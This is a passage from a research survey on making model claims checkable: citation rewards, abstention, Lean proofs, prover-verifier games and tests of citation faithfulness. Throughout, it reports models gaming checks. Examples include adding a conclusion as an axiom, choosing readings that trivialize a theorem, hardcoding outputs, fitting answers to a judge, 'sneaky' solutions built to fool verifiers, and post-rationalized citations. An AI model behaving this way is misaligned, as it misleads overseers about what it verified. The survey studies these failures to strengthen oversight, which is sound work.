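The clearest evidence that citation rewards can improve accuracy comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*. They trained models on questions that have a short answer, such as a name, but take several searches to solve. The usual reward for this task is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model can earn full reward by guessing correctly after checking only some of the clues.

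The citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) method breaks each question into single factual statements about people, places or things that the model has to identify. A statement counts only if the response identifies everything the statement refers to, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. The last condition prevents the model from earning rewards for well-sourced facts unrelated to its answer. The software also reads at most 20 cited pages, so the model can't earn a higher reward by citing hundreds.

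A wrong answer still earns nothing. A right answer earns 0.7 plus up to 0.3, depending on how many statements it satisfies compared with the best attempt at the same question. If the best attempt satisfies eight statements, a right answer that satisfies four earns 0.85.

The researchers compared this reward with the usual one on questions that break down into about ten statements each. Before reinforcement learning, the cited pages supported an average of 6.2 statements per response from the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters. Training on right answers alone reduced this to 5.3, while CaRR raised it to 6.6. Both rewards made the model more accurate on the full benchmark. With the same text limit as in training, accuracy reached 16.0% with training on right answers alone and 17.9% with CaRR. CaRR's advantage was larger when the models could read twice as much text (24.8%, compared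 with 18.9%).

The size and timing of the reward matter a great deal. The following figures are averages over four benchmarks for the smaller model (4 billion parameters).

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers only | 28.7% |
| Right answers, with 30% of the reward for citations | 36.6% |
| Right answers, with 50% of the reward for citations | 32.4% |
| Citations on wrong answers rewarded too | 27.1% |

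Rewarding citations on wrong answers did slightly worse than ignoring citations. When few attempts at a question are right, a well-cited wrong answer can score above average, and training then makes that answer more likely.

This suggests that a trainer should reward a check label only if the claim is true, which is feasible for dates and names but not for most causal claims. This rule would also give the model no incentive to write good labels for claims that turn out to be false, where an overseer needs them most.

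### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search model that could reply "not enough information". Their citation reward has two parts. One measures how many of the facts needed for the answer, listed in advance, appear in the cited documents. The other penalizes irrelevant citations, because a model could otherwise cover every fact by citing everything it retrieved. Training puts the answer reward and both citation parts on the same scale, then weights them 2 for the answer, 3 for coverage and −1 for irrelevant citations.

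Check labels need a similar penalty. Without one, a model could improve its chance of including a good check by naming ten for each claim, and the overseer would have to read them all.

The answer reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. The abstention reward is hard to set. When the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and fixed this reward at only 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions.

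This collapse probably happened because the training method scales rewards within each group of attempts. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training measures how many standard deviations each reward is from the group's average. If 15 attempts are wrong and one abstains, the average reward is about 0.003 and the standard deviation about 0.012, so abstaining is 3.9 standard deviations above average. A right answer worth 1 would be exactly as far above average if the other 15 attempts were wrong. The size of the reward for abstaining therefore makes no difference until the model gets some answers right. A trainer who used the same method and gave a tiny reward for the label "no check exists" could easily end up with a model that puts it on every claim.

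The researchers solved this by basing the reward for abstaining on how often an earlier version of the model answered each question correctly. With their best setting, abstaining earns a reward of about 0.13 on a question that the earlier model got right half the time, and about 0.45 on one that it got right one time in twenty. The reward falls if the model abstains more often than expected. Compared with giving no reward for abstaining, this method raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%, but slightly lowered the share of all questions answered correctly, from 55.2% to 52.9%. A trainer could similarly base the credit for "no check exists" on how often auditors have found a check for claims of that kind.

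This comparison changed the reward for abstaining but not the reward for citations. The main results also don't measure citation quality, so we can't tell from this comparison whether better citations made the answers more accurate.

### Learning to find the right source

Naming a check requires knowing where to look. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained this skill separately by removing a citation from a scientific paper and asking a model to find the cited paper. The model could take five actions, such as searching an index of papers or inspecting a result. It received a reward of 1 for the right paper and 0 for any other, so the reward did not depend on an LLM judge that the model could fool.

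The base model had 4 billion parameters and found the right paper 49.4% of the time. After training on only 350 passages from 2024, it found 59.8% of the papers cited in a test set from 2025, none of which appeared as answers in the 2024 data. Most of the gain came from better searching, since the right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of passages, up from 58.6%. Accuracy on biomedical papers also rose, from 42.9% to 54.1%, although all the training passages came from computer science. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, did better without this training, finding 72.0% of the papers in the main test.

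These results suggest that a little training helps even a small model find the right place to look, which is encouraging for check labels. But the task is easier than real research because the researchers kept only passages for which a simple search had already found the cited paper. The model also writes no claims of its own, so the experiment doesn't measure whether training makes answers more accurate. Nor does it test whether the cited paper supports the passage, since the model is rewarded for finding that paper even if the author cited the wrong one.

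### What a supporting source leaves open

Apart from the reward for finding papers, all these citation rewards depend on whether a source agrees with a claim, so they test only the first of Mayo's two conditions for evidence. If the model cites a press release from the council saying its lanes caused the fall in injuries, the model's causal claim earns the full reward.

A partial contradiction also lowers the score fairly little. Zhu and colleagues told their judge to count a claim as partly supported even if a small portion of it contradicts the source. A sentence that describes a council vote correctly but gets the date wrong could therefore score 0.67 if the judge considers the source relevant, even though an overseer who looked up the minutes would call the date false.

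A reward comes closer to testing for refutation if the model doesn't choose the evidence. DeepRubric's content reward includes factual criteria that come with documents selected before the model starts writing. Zhu and colleagues tested these criteria on 750 reports by changing three to five facts in each, such as names and dates. The judge scored the original higher than the altered version in all but 46 cases. With criteria that a model had written from the question and some search results, it failed to do so in 99 cases. This test is easier than real oversight, because the judge only had to give a lower score to a report with several errors. It would probably miss a single error more often.

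The judge can also share the trained model's weaknesses. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the starting model for training. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, close to the 59.6 reached with GPT models as judges. Using such a judge could save money, but a model and a judge with the same origin are likely to get many of the same facts wrong. High rewards can also be misleading. A version of DR Tulu that skipped supervised fine-tuning earned the highest reward in training but did far worse on outside benchmarks. The researchers suspect that one cause was the model learning to fit its answers to its particular judge.

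Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers on 164 decisions about whether cited pages supported a statement, and the judge was right on about 156. That is a good result for a small sample, but all the responses came from the model before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how reliable the judge remained once training could reward the model for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

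Even a perfect judge of support would accept a claim copied from a source that is wrong or out of date. The abstention experiment used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and much of DeepRubric's training material also came from a 2018 copy, so a claim that was true then but is false now could earn full marks in either. Some judges don't require the text of the source. When Shao and colleagues evaluated answers about genetic diseases, they told the judge to accept a source with only a title available if the title suggested the paper was relevant.

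A check label could guard against faulty sources by naming a second source that gets its information independently. For the injury counts, hospital admissions would be a better check on the police records than a newspaper article based on those records, because the hospital figures could differ from the police figures.

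## Experiments with programs and formal proofs as checks

Running a program or a proof checker (software that tests every step of a formal proof) takes no judgement, so these are the firmest checks a label could name. Everyone who runs the same program on the same data should get the same result, whereas a judge can be wrong about whether a source supports a claim. But a model must first translate its sentence into code or logic (formalization), and neither check can show whether that translation is right.

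### Letting a program work out the answer

In 2022, researchers began asking language models to write programs instead of working out answers in prose. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used questions such as how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The model wrote a few lines of Python that multiplied 5 by 3 and subtracted the result from 23, and a Python interpreter ran the code to compute the answer. On a standard set of school word problems, the model got 72.0% right with programs and 65.6% with prose. The researchers then replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with prose. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) reported an average gain of about 12% across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions.

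Models no longer need this help with school arithmetic, but programs have another advantage for check labels. The program produces the answer, so a reader can see the calculation behind it, whereas a model can attach a citation to an answer it has already written. Faithful Chain-of-Thought (2023) was designed so that the reasoning shown is what produces the answer. The model translates a question into a language that a solver can run, such as Python for arithmetic or a planning language for planning tasks, and the solver's output becomes the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023) does the same for logic problems and notes that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

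That condition often failed in the early experiments. PAL got 28% of the school problems wrong, and nearly all of the errors must have been in the programs, because interpreters don't make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Solvers still seem to help small models reason soundly. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), researchers read the reasoning behind a small Llama model's right answers. The reasoning was sound 72% of the time when the model reasoned in prose and 85% of the time with a method that used a logic solver.

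### A program for the injury figure

The claim that injuries on the streets with cycle lanes fell by 18% takes three lines of Python:

```
before = 250
after = 205
print(100 * (before - after) / before)
```

The program prints 18.0, but that confirms only the arithmetic. A better program would also get the counts from the police records, roughly like this:

```
records = read("police_collisions.csv")
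before = count_injuries(records, lane_streets, year_before)
after = count_injuries(records, lane_streets, year_after)
print(100 * (before - after) / before)
```

This version could print 11 or 25, so it is a refuting check. It also shows the overseer which choices the claim depends on, such as which streets belong in `lane_streets`, when each year starts and whether a bruise counts as an injury. A model could make the fall look larger by leaving out a street where injuries rose, and the program would still run without errors.

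A model could also skip the calculation and write `print(18)`. A trainer can catch that by changing the records and running the program again. If the output stays at 18 whatever the records contain, the program isn't testing the claim.

### Tying numbers to records

Some systems require a link between each number and its record. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol for applications that answer questions from a statistical database. The application first fetches the relevant records, each with an identifier, a value, a unit and a note of what it measures, where and when. For example, a record might give the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.7%. When the model writes a number, it is supposed to attach the identifier of the record it used. The display software then compares the number with the record and decides how to show it.

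| What the model writes | How the software shows it |
|---|---|
| 5.7%, with the record's identifier | Verified |
| 6%, with the identifier | Verified if the rules allow rounding to a whole number, otherwise flagged |
| 7.5%, with the identifier | Flagged, because it doesn't match the record |
| 5.7%, with no identifier | Bare, meaning unchecked |

Solatorio proves that the software marks a number as verified only if a matching record exists. The model can't produce the mark by typing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software computes the mark itself.

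The guarantee holds only if the record is correct and the model chose the right one. The rules compare the number and its unit, but not the words around it. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7% and attached the Philippine record, the number would still pass, though a reader who opened the record would see the mistake. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark to mean that the whole answer is right. Coverage is another weakness, since a model that rarely attaches identifiers leaves most of its numbers unmarked.

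For the injury claim, PCN could compare 250 and 205 with the police database, but it would leave 18% unverified unless the database also listed the percentage. The three-line program could check the 18%, but not the two counts it is calculated from.

### Turning a claim into a query

*Evergreen* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) checks claims about collections of text too large for a model to read at once, such as thousands of restaurant reviews. A language model translates each claim into a database query. For the claim "All McDonald's locations have multiple complaints about poor service quality," the query uses a model to flag reviews that complain about poor service, counts the complaints at each location, and tests whether every count is at least two.

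The query's logical form determines what would refute the claim. A single location with fewer than two complaints refutes the claim that every location has at least two, so the software can stop once it finds one. One satisfied reviewer confirms "Some reviewers enjoy the chicken salad", but refuting it requires checking all the reviews. The system also cites the reviews that justify its verdict. This is close to what the third field of a check label requires, and the software derives it from the query instead of relying on the model's description.

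Reading every review takes a lot of computation, so the system can also read them in random order and stop once the result is clear. Checking the result repeatedly as the sample grows normally raises the chance of a false result. *Evergreen* uses a statistical method that keeps this chance below a chosen limit however many times the result is checked. However, it confirms a claim about "all" cases once the sample gives enough confidence that the true share is close to 100%, within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, it could confirm "all locations" when up to one location in twenty was an exception. A label based on that check should therefore read "at least 95% of locations".

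In a test on 16 claims about three sets of restaurant reviews, the system reached a perfect F1 score with a strong model. With a much weaker model, it did better than a strong model that judged the claims directly, at one forty-eighth of the cost. The test was very small, and a verdict is reliable only if the query captures what the claim means. For example, someone who reads "multiple" as "at least five" would need a different query. The system also assumes that the model classifies each review correctly, and a correct verdict about the reviews may not hold for customers who never wrote one.

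*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes this sort of assumption explicit. Its system checks the calculations around a language model and issues a certificate that lists its assumptions, for instance that another model has judged correctly whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. In a test with planted contradictions, the system caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, while a simpler method based on text similarity could catch them all only with a false-alarm rate of at least 26.6%. A check label could include a similar list of assumptions, which would show the overseer what the mechanical part of the check doesn't cover.

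### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement, a proof and sometimes axioms, which are assumptions that the author adds without proving them. A small core program, called the kernel, checks every step of the proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the English sentence it is supposed to express.

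Two public claims show why "verified in Lean" is not enough for a label. Computer scientists have long asked whether P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *p-neq-np-lean*, a collection of Lean files, comes with the description "machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP". Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. At least one of them must be wrong, even if Lean's proof checker accepted both. The files for P ≠ NP take two results as axioms instead of proving them, so a reader should start with those axioms and the definitions.

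Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. They had several systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks without proving them. A translation compiled if Lean accepted it as well formed, and it counted as faithful if it also received at least 9 out of 10 from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a random sample of 59 cases, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times.

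The researchers' own system let GPT-5.2 look up definitions and gave it Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed the test. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so more than a quarter of the translations that compiled differed in meaning from the textbook.

One of the errors would be easy to miss. According to the textbook, any nonempty set of square matrices that is closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same. But some matrices have no inverse, and Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of such a matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version, yet doesn't contain the identity. Other systems produced tautologies, formal statements that are true whether or not the textbook's claim is,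 so proving one doesn't test the claim.

When GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced more faithful translations, but also more that compiled and were unfaithful. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, 45 of which passed the researchers' test of faithfulness. With the error messages, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76. Rewarding a model only for getting Lean to accept its statements would probably produce many such failures.

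Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, even though neither model had tools. It rejected another 54 translations that compiled, but most of these rejections seem to have been the judge's mistakes. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real errors in only 4 of the 54, and in nine cases where GPT-5.2 gave the two models' translations different grades, Lean proved that the translations were equivalent. The true number of errors could be higher, because nobody reviewed the accepted translations and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. The same review process had also missed about one in six of the errors that humans found in earlier translations.

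A judge that is good enough to train a weak model may penalize a strong one mostly for correct work. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of a model's translations are bad, 79% of the rejections are justified, but if only 1% are bad, that falls to 8%.

### When the same model translates and proves

A model that has to prove something could make the job easier by changing what it proves. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The researchers used four conditions:

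| Condition | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Translate the problem, choose an answer and prove it |
| Directed | Do the same for a given answer, once for "true" and once for "false" |
| Nudged | As in the directed condition, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough |
| Two-stage | Translate first, then write the proof without changing the translation |

In the directed and nudged conditions, a faithful translation should allow at most one of the two answers to be proved, so a model that proved both must have changed the problem or found a flaw in it. Models rarely proved both, and they reported failure in 40 to 76% of attempts instead of forcing a proof. Across the first three conditions, a judge model examined 124 wrong answers and found that 95 came from faithful translations. Kim and colleagues concluded that models did not systematically game the task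 when they translated and proved in a single step, though the study may have missed some unfaithful translations.

Separating the translation from the proof mostly changed where the errors appeared. GPT-5 added new axioms while writing the proof in 107 of 909 attempts, despite the instruction to leave the translation alone. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Software can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but the translation was sometimes wrong from the start, and comparing the stages cannot reveal that error.

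In one problem that shows the difference, a premise said where someone had won, while the conclusion was about winning at an event held in that place. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly but couldn't reach the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported its answer as uncertain, which was at least a sign that something was wrong.

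In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The proof was valid, but the answer was wrong, and the judge model missed the error. A label that names a Lean proof should list the axioms, which Lean can print automatically, and put each formal premise next to the English one. The list would expose a conclusion added as an axiom, but someone would still have to compare the premises to catch a mistranslation like this one.

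Another risk of translating a whole proof is that the model may correct errors as it translates. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, planted small errors in written proofs, for example by changing "2x = 14" to "2x = 16". A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could reject it, but the seven models they tested often restored the original number. Lean might then accept the corrected proof, and the reader would believe that the written one had passed. Claim splitters have the same fault when they correct a wrong date without flagging the change.

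### How much reading a proof can save

A recent result in computer science shows what a proof label can achieve when the statement is right. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a logical formula, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs exponential time in the worst case. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, and Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives a short account of the refutation. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, with a proof in Lean.

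With a Lean proof, an overseer has to read only the formal statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, rather than follow a long and unfamiliar argument. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He deliberately didn't judge the proof, but established that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. The statement gives a weaker bound on the running time than OpenAI's paper does, but the bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. For another set of AI-written proofs, described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to check the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

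The saving applies only to what the formal statement covers. Szeider also worked out that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true and important, but "AI finds a faster way to solve 3-SAT" would mislead most readers. The first field of the label, which restates the claim, would have to make clear that the speed-up applies only to inputs too large for any computer to store.

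The proof that Lean checked may also differ from the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper, according to which AI models compared the two proofs and the match was not checked mechanically. The Lean proof establishes the refutation by itself, but a difference would matter to someone who wants to learn from the printed argument or reuse one of its steps.

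Few sentences in a report on cycle lanes can be written as formal statements. Lean could confirm that 205 is 18% less than 250, but its library has no agreed definitions of "injury" or "caused". If a model wrote its own definitions, the overseer would have to check them, which could easily take longer than checking the original claim.

### Training a model to be easy to check

The checks described so far are outside the answer, but researchers have also tried to train models to write answers that a weaker reader can check directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate.

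The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. Its reward was highest for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it was helpful, and for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier when it was sneaky. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

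Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. By the end, the helpful solutions were about as easy to judge as those the model had written before training, and many more of them were right. In a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. One late example had correct arithmetic but turned the words of the problem into the wrong equation, which is also the step where the Lean translations went wrong.

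The results depended on the relative size of the two models. The method worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, the later training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The researchers say they may not have found the right settings for these cases.

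Training the model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. They suggest splitting the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the answer right, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%.

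Those models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also point out that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. But the idea would suit check labels, because a developer could train a separate model to label the main model's answers. The main model would stay unchanged, so labelling wouldn't make its answers worse.

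The drawback is that every label would then be an explanation written afterwards. The translator has to present the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was 43% of the time, and the translator's steps may differ from the solver's. As with post-rationalized citations, this matters mainly to an overseer who doesn't run the check.

Both experiments also needed problems with known answers, because the reward depends on whether a solution is correct. A trainer could use the same game for labels on claims about dates or sums, rewarding the sneaky role for false claims that still pass their named checks.

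### Finding a counterexample

An opponent can challenge a claim by looking for a case where it fails, such as a list that a sorting program puts in the wrong order.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked them to find, for each program, a valid input that makes it give the wrong output. The errors were subtle. Half of the programs had passed about 17 tests or more before failing, and the researchers removed those that random inputs could break within a minute. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on fewer than 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied it could solve nearly half of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%.

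If a model finds counterexamples for only 9% of incorrect programs, a failed search is very weak evidence that a program is correct. For an overseer who thinks the program is as likely to be wrong as right, a failed search lowers the chance that it is wrong only from 50% to about 48%. A label that reads "no counterexample found" should therefore include how often the same search succeeds on programs known to be wrong.

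Those models are nearly two years old, and current ones seem to have no published score on this benchmark. In mathematics, however, AI has found counterexamples that people had failed to find for decades. noze describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. Computer-checked proofs can also refute claims about algorithms. In August, Bernstein (2026) drew attention to one in which three cryptographers showed that a proposed algorithm for a problem in quantum computing must take exponential time or almost always fail.

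Some counterexamples are harder to check than a badly sorted list. The one for Erdős's problem is an infinite family of arrangements, and OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to examine the proof that it works. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence had also translated the paper into Lean. According to a mathematician quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the formal statement was that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. Lean had checked that implication, but not the theorem. An accurate label would name both the Lean proof and the theorem it assumes.

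## Experiments on whether a citation shows what the model used

A label can name a good check, such as a proof or the minutes of a meeting, and still give a false impression of where the claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it. A post-rationalized citation can support the claim even though the model made the claim from what it learned in training. A reader can't distinguish such a citation from a faithful one by looking at it.

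### When the model's real source matters

Faithfulness matters mainly for the claims that nobody checks. Unchecked dates that a model takes from the council's minutes should be nearly as reliable as the minutes, but dates it takes from memory are only as reliable as its memory, which may be poor for a small city's council. Faithfulness also matters when the council corrects its minutes, because a model that reads them will give the new date, while a model that relies on memory may repeat the old one and cite the corrected minutes for it.

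Check labels have an advantage over ordinary citations here, because the check that could refute a claim doesn't have to be the model's source for it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should say so. An honest and useful label could read "recalled from memory; the minutes would show if the date is wrong". But the model would have to report correctly which claims came from memory, and experiments with citations suggest this is difficult.

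### Planting the answer's words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a test of whether a model's citations depend on what a passage means or only on matching words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a different model and give this example:

1. The model receives five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answers "Heath Ledger" and cites passage 1, an article about Ledger that supports the answer.
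2. The researchers copy four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. They leave passage 1 unchanged.
3. They ask the same question again.
4. The model gives the same answer but now cites passage 4.

If the model had cited passage 1 because it found the answer there, it would have had no obvious reason to switch.

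In the original experiment, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations. It cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated question. The rate was 57% for passages the model had marked as relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. In one case, the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited it for the claim that Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

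Command R+ could cite several passages at once, and in the Nixon example it kept its two original citations and added a third, which is weaker evidence against the original two than replacing them would have been. The percentages exclude cases where the copied words didn't reappear in the new answer. If we count those as cases where planting had no effect, the 57% falls to 39%.

Khan and Bhuyan made the test stricter by requiring exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to replace a citation rather than add one. They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the same passage when the planted words are absent. In their main test, which used retrieved but uncited passages, this rate is zero by design because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and they had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

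The control matters more in another version of the test, which planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in the answer 79 to 90% of the time. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because the test used only passages that the model already cited. The high rate with planted words is therefore not, by itself, evidence of post-rationalization.

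### Rewarding right answers does not improve citations

Khan and Bhuyan used the main test to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The rewards depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. The table shows how often a citation moved to the planted passage. Each dataset supplied about 500 questions. The passages came from Wikipedia for the first three datasets and from other web pages for RAGTruth.

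| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved on the base model. R-Search scored three points worse on RAGTruth, the only difference too large to attribute to chance. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the model cited.

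The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. That is half the base rate of moved citations on NQ and HAGRID, so the study might well have missed an effect there even if training had prevented a third of them. The agents had also learned to search in several rounds, but here they had to answer from five passages that the researchers supplied, and Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions. They might cite differently when they search for themselves.

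Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. This penalty would not require an LLM judge, unlike most rewards for supported citations. However, they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to distrust passages that end in an odd fragment. A trainer would need to vary where the words go, and then measure faithfulness with a different test.

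### What a moved citation proves

A passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly answers the question, and the prompt told the model to use only the numbered passages. Khan and Bhuyan concede that when the model cited the altered passage, it may therefore have been following the prompt rather than citing unfaithfully. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

Wallat and colleagues had tried to answer this objection by giving Command R+ only the altered passage and asking the question again. The model reproduced the original statement in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. They concluded that most altered passages did not contain the claim. This only partly answers the objection, because the model still reproduced the statement about half as often with the altered passages as with the cited ones.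 Some of those successes probably came from memory, but the researchers did not ask the question without any passages, which would have shown how many.

Even if the altered passage offers no real support, a moved citation shows only how the model chose what to cite, not where the answer came from. The model might have learned from passage 1 that Ledger plays the Joker, then picked a passage to cite by matching words. The planting test is therefore good evidence that citations are easy to divert, but a poor way to estimate how many answers came from memory.

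### Removing or changing the evidence

Another approach is to delete a passage and see whether the answer changes. In an example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a small Qwen model had to decide whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Deleting one of the passages it cited had little effect on its response, while seven uncited passages each had a larger effect. This contrast is less striking than it sounds because the researchers normally counted a passage as influential if its effect was at least the median for that question, so about half the passages would qualify whatever the model did. Their measure also depended mostly on changes in wording, which can occur when the answer stays the same. They ran this test only on selected examples because ten passages require eleven runs per question.

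Deletion also fails when the evidence is redundant. If two passages give the same date, deleting either one may not change the output, even if the model took the date from that passage. Deleting both may not change it either if the model also learned the date in training.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this problem by changing the evidence. They take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, and replace it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model then gives the false value, it relied on the passages, and if it repeats the original, it relied on memory. For example, one model still wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 after the researchers changed the date to 1866, and it cited two of the altered passages. On another question, it used the altered date and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967.

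Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model. The share of answers that came from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% for the Llama model (8 billion). The four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to answers from the passages, so a reader could tell almost nothing from the presence of a citation about whether the model had used the passages.

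Small details of the method affect the measured rate. At first, passage titles still contained the original value, so a model that read the right date in a title appeared to have remembered it. Fixing this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The smaller change probably gives the fairer estimate, because rejecting an absurd date is good judgement.

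In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered date with a warning that it looked wrong. This response is the most useful one for an overseer because it shows that the source conflicts with the model's memory. A check label could include the same warning.

These rates are well below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, partly because planting tests how a model chooses a citation, while changing a value tests where the answer came from. A model could get nearly all its answers from the passages and still often cite a passage it didn't use.

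Changing a value also creates a conflict between the model's memory and its source that is usually absent. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original value for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them. A model that can produce an answer from memory may therefore still use its sources. When memory and source agree, there may be no clear fact about which one the model used.

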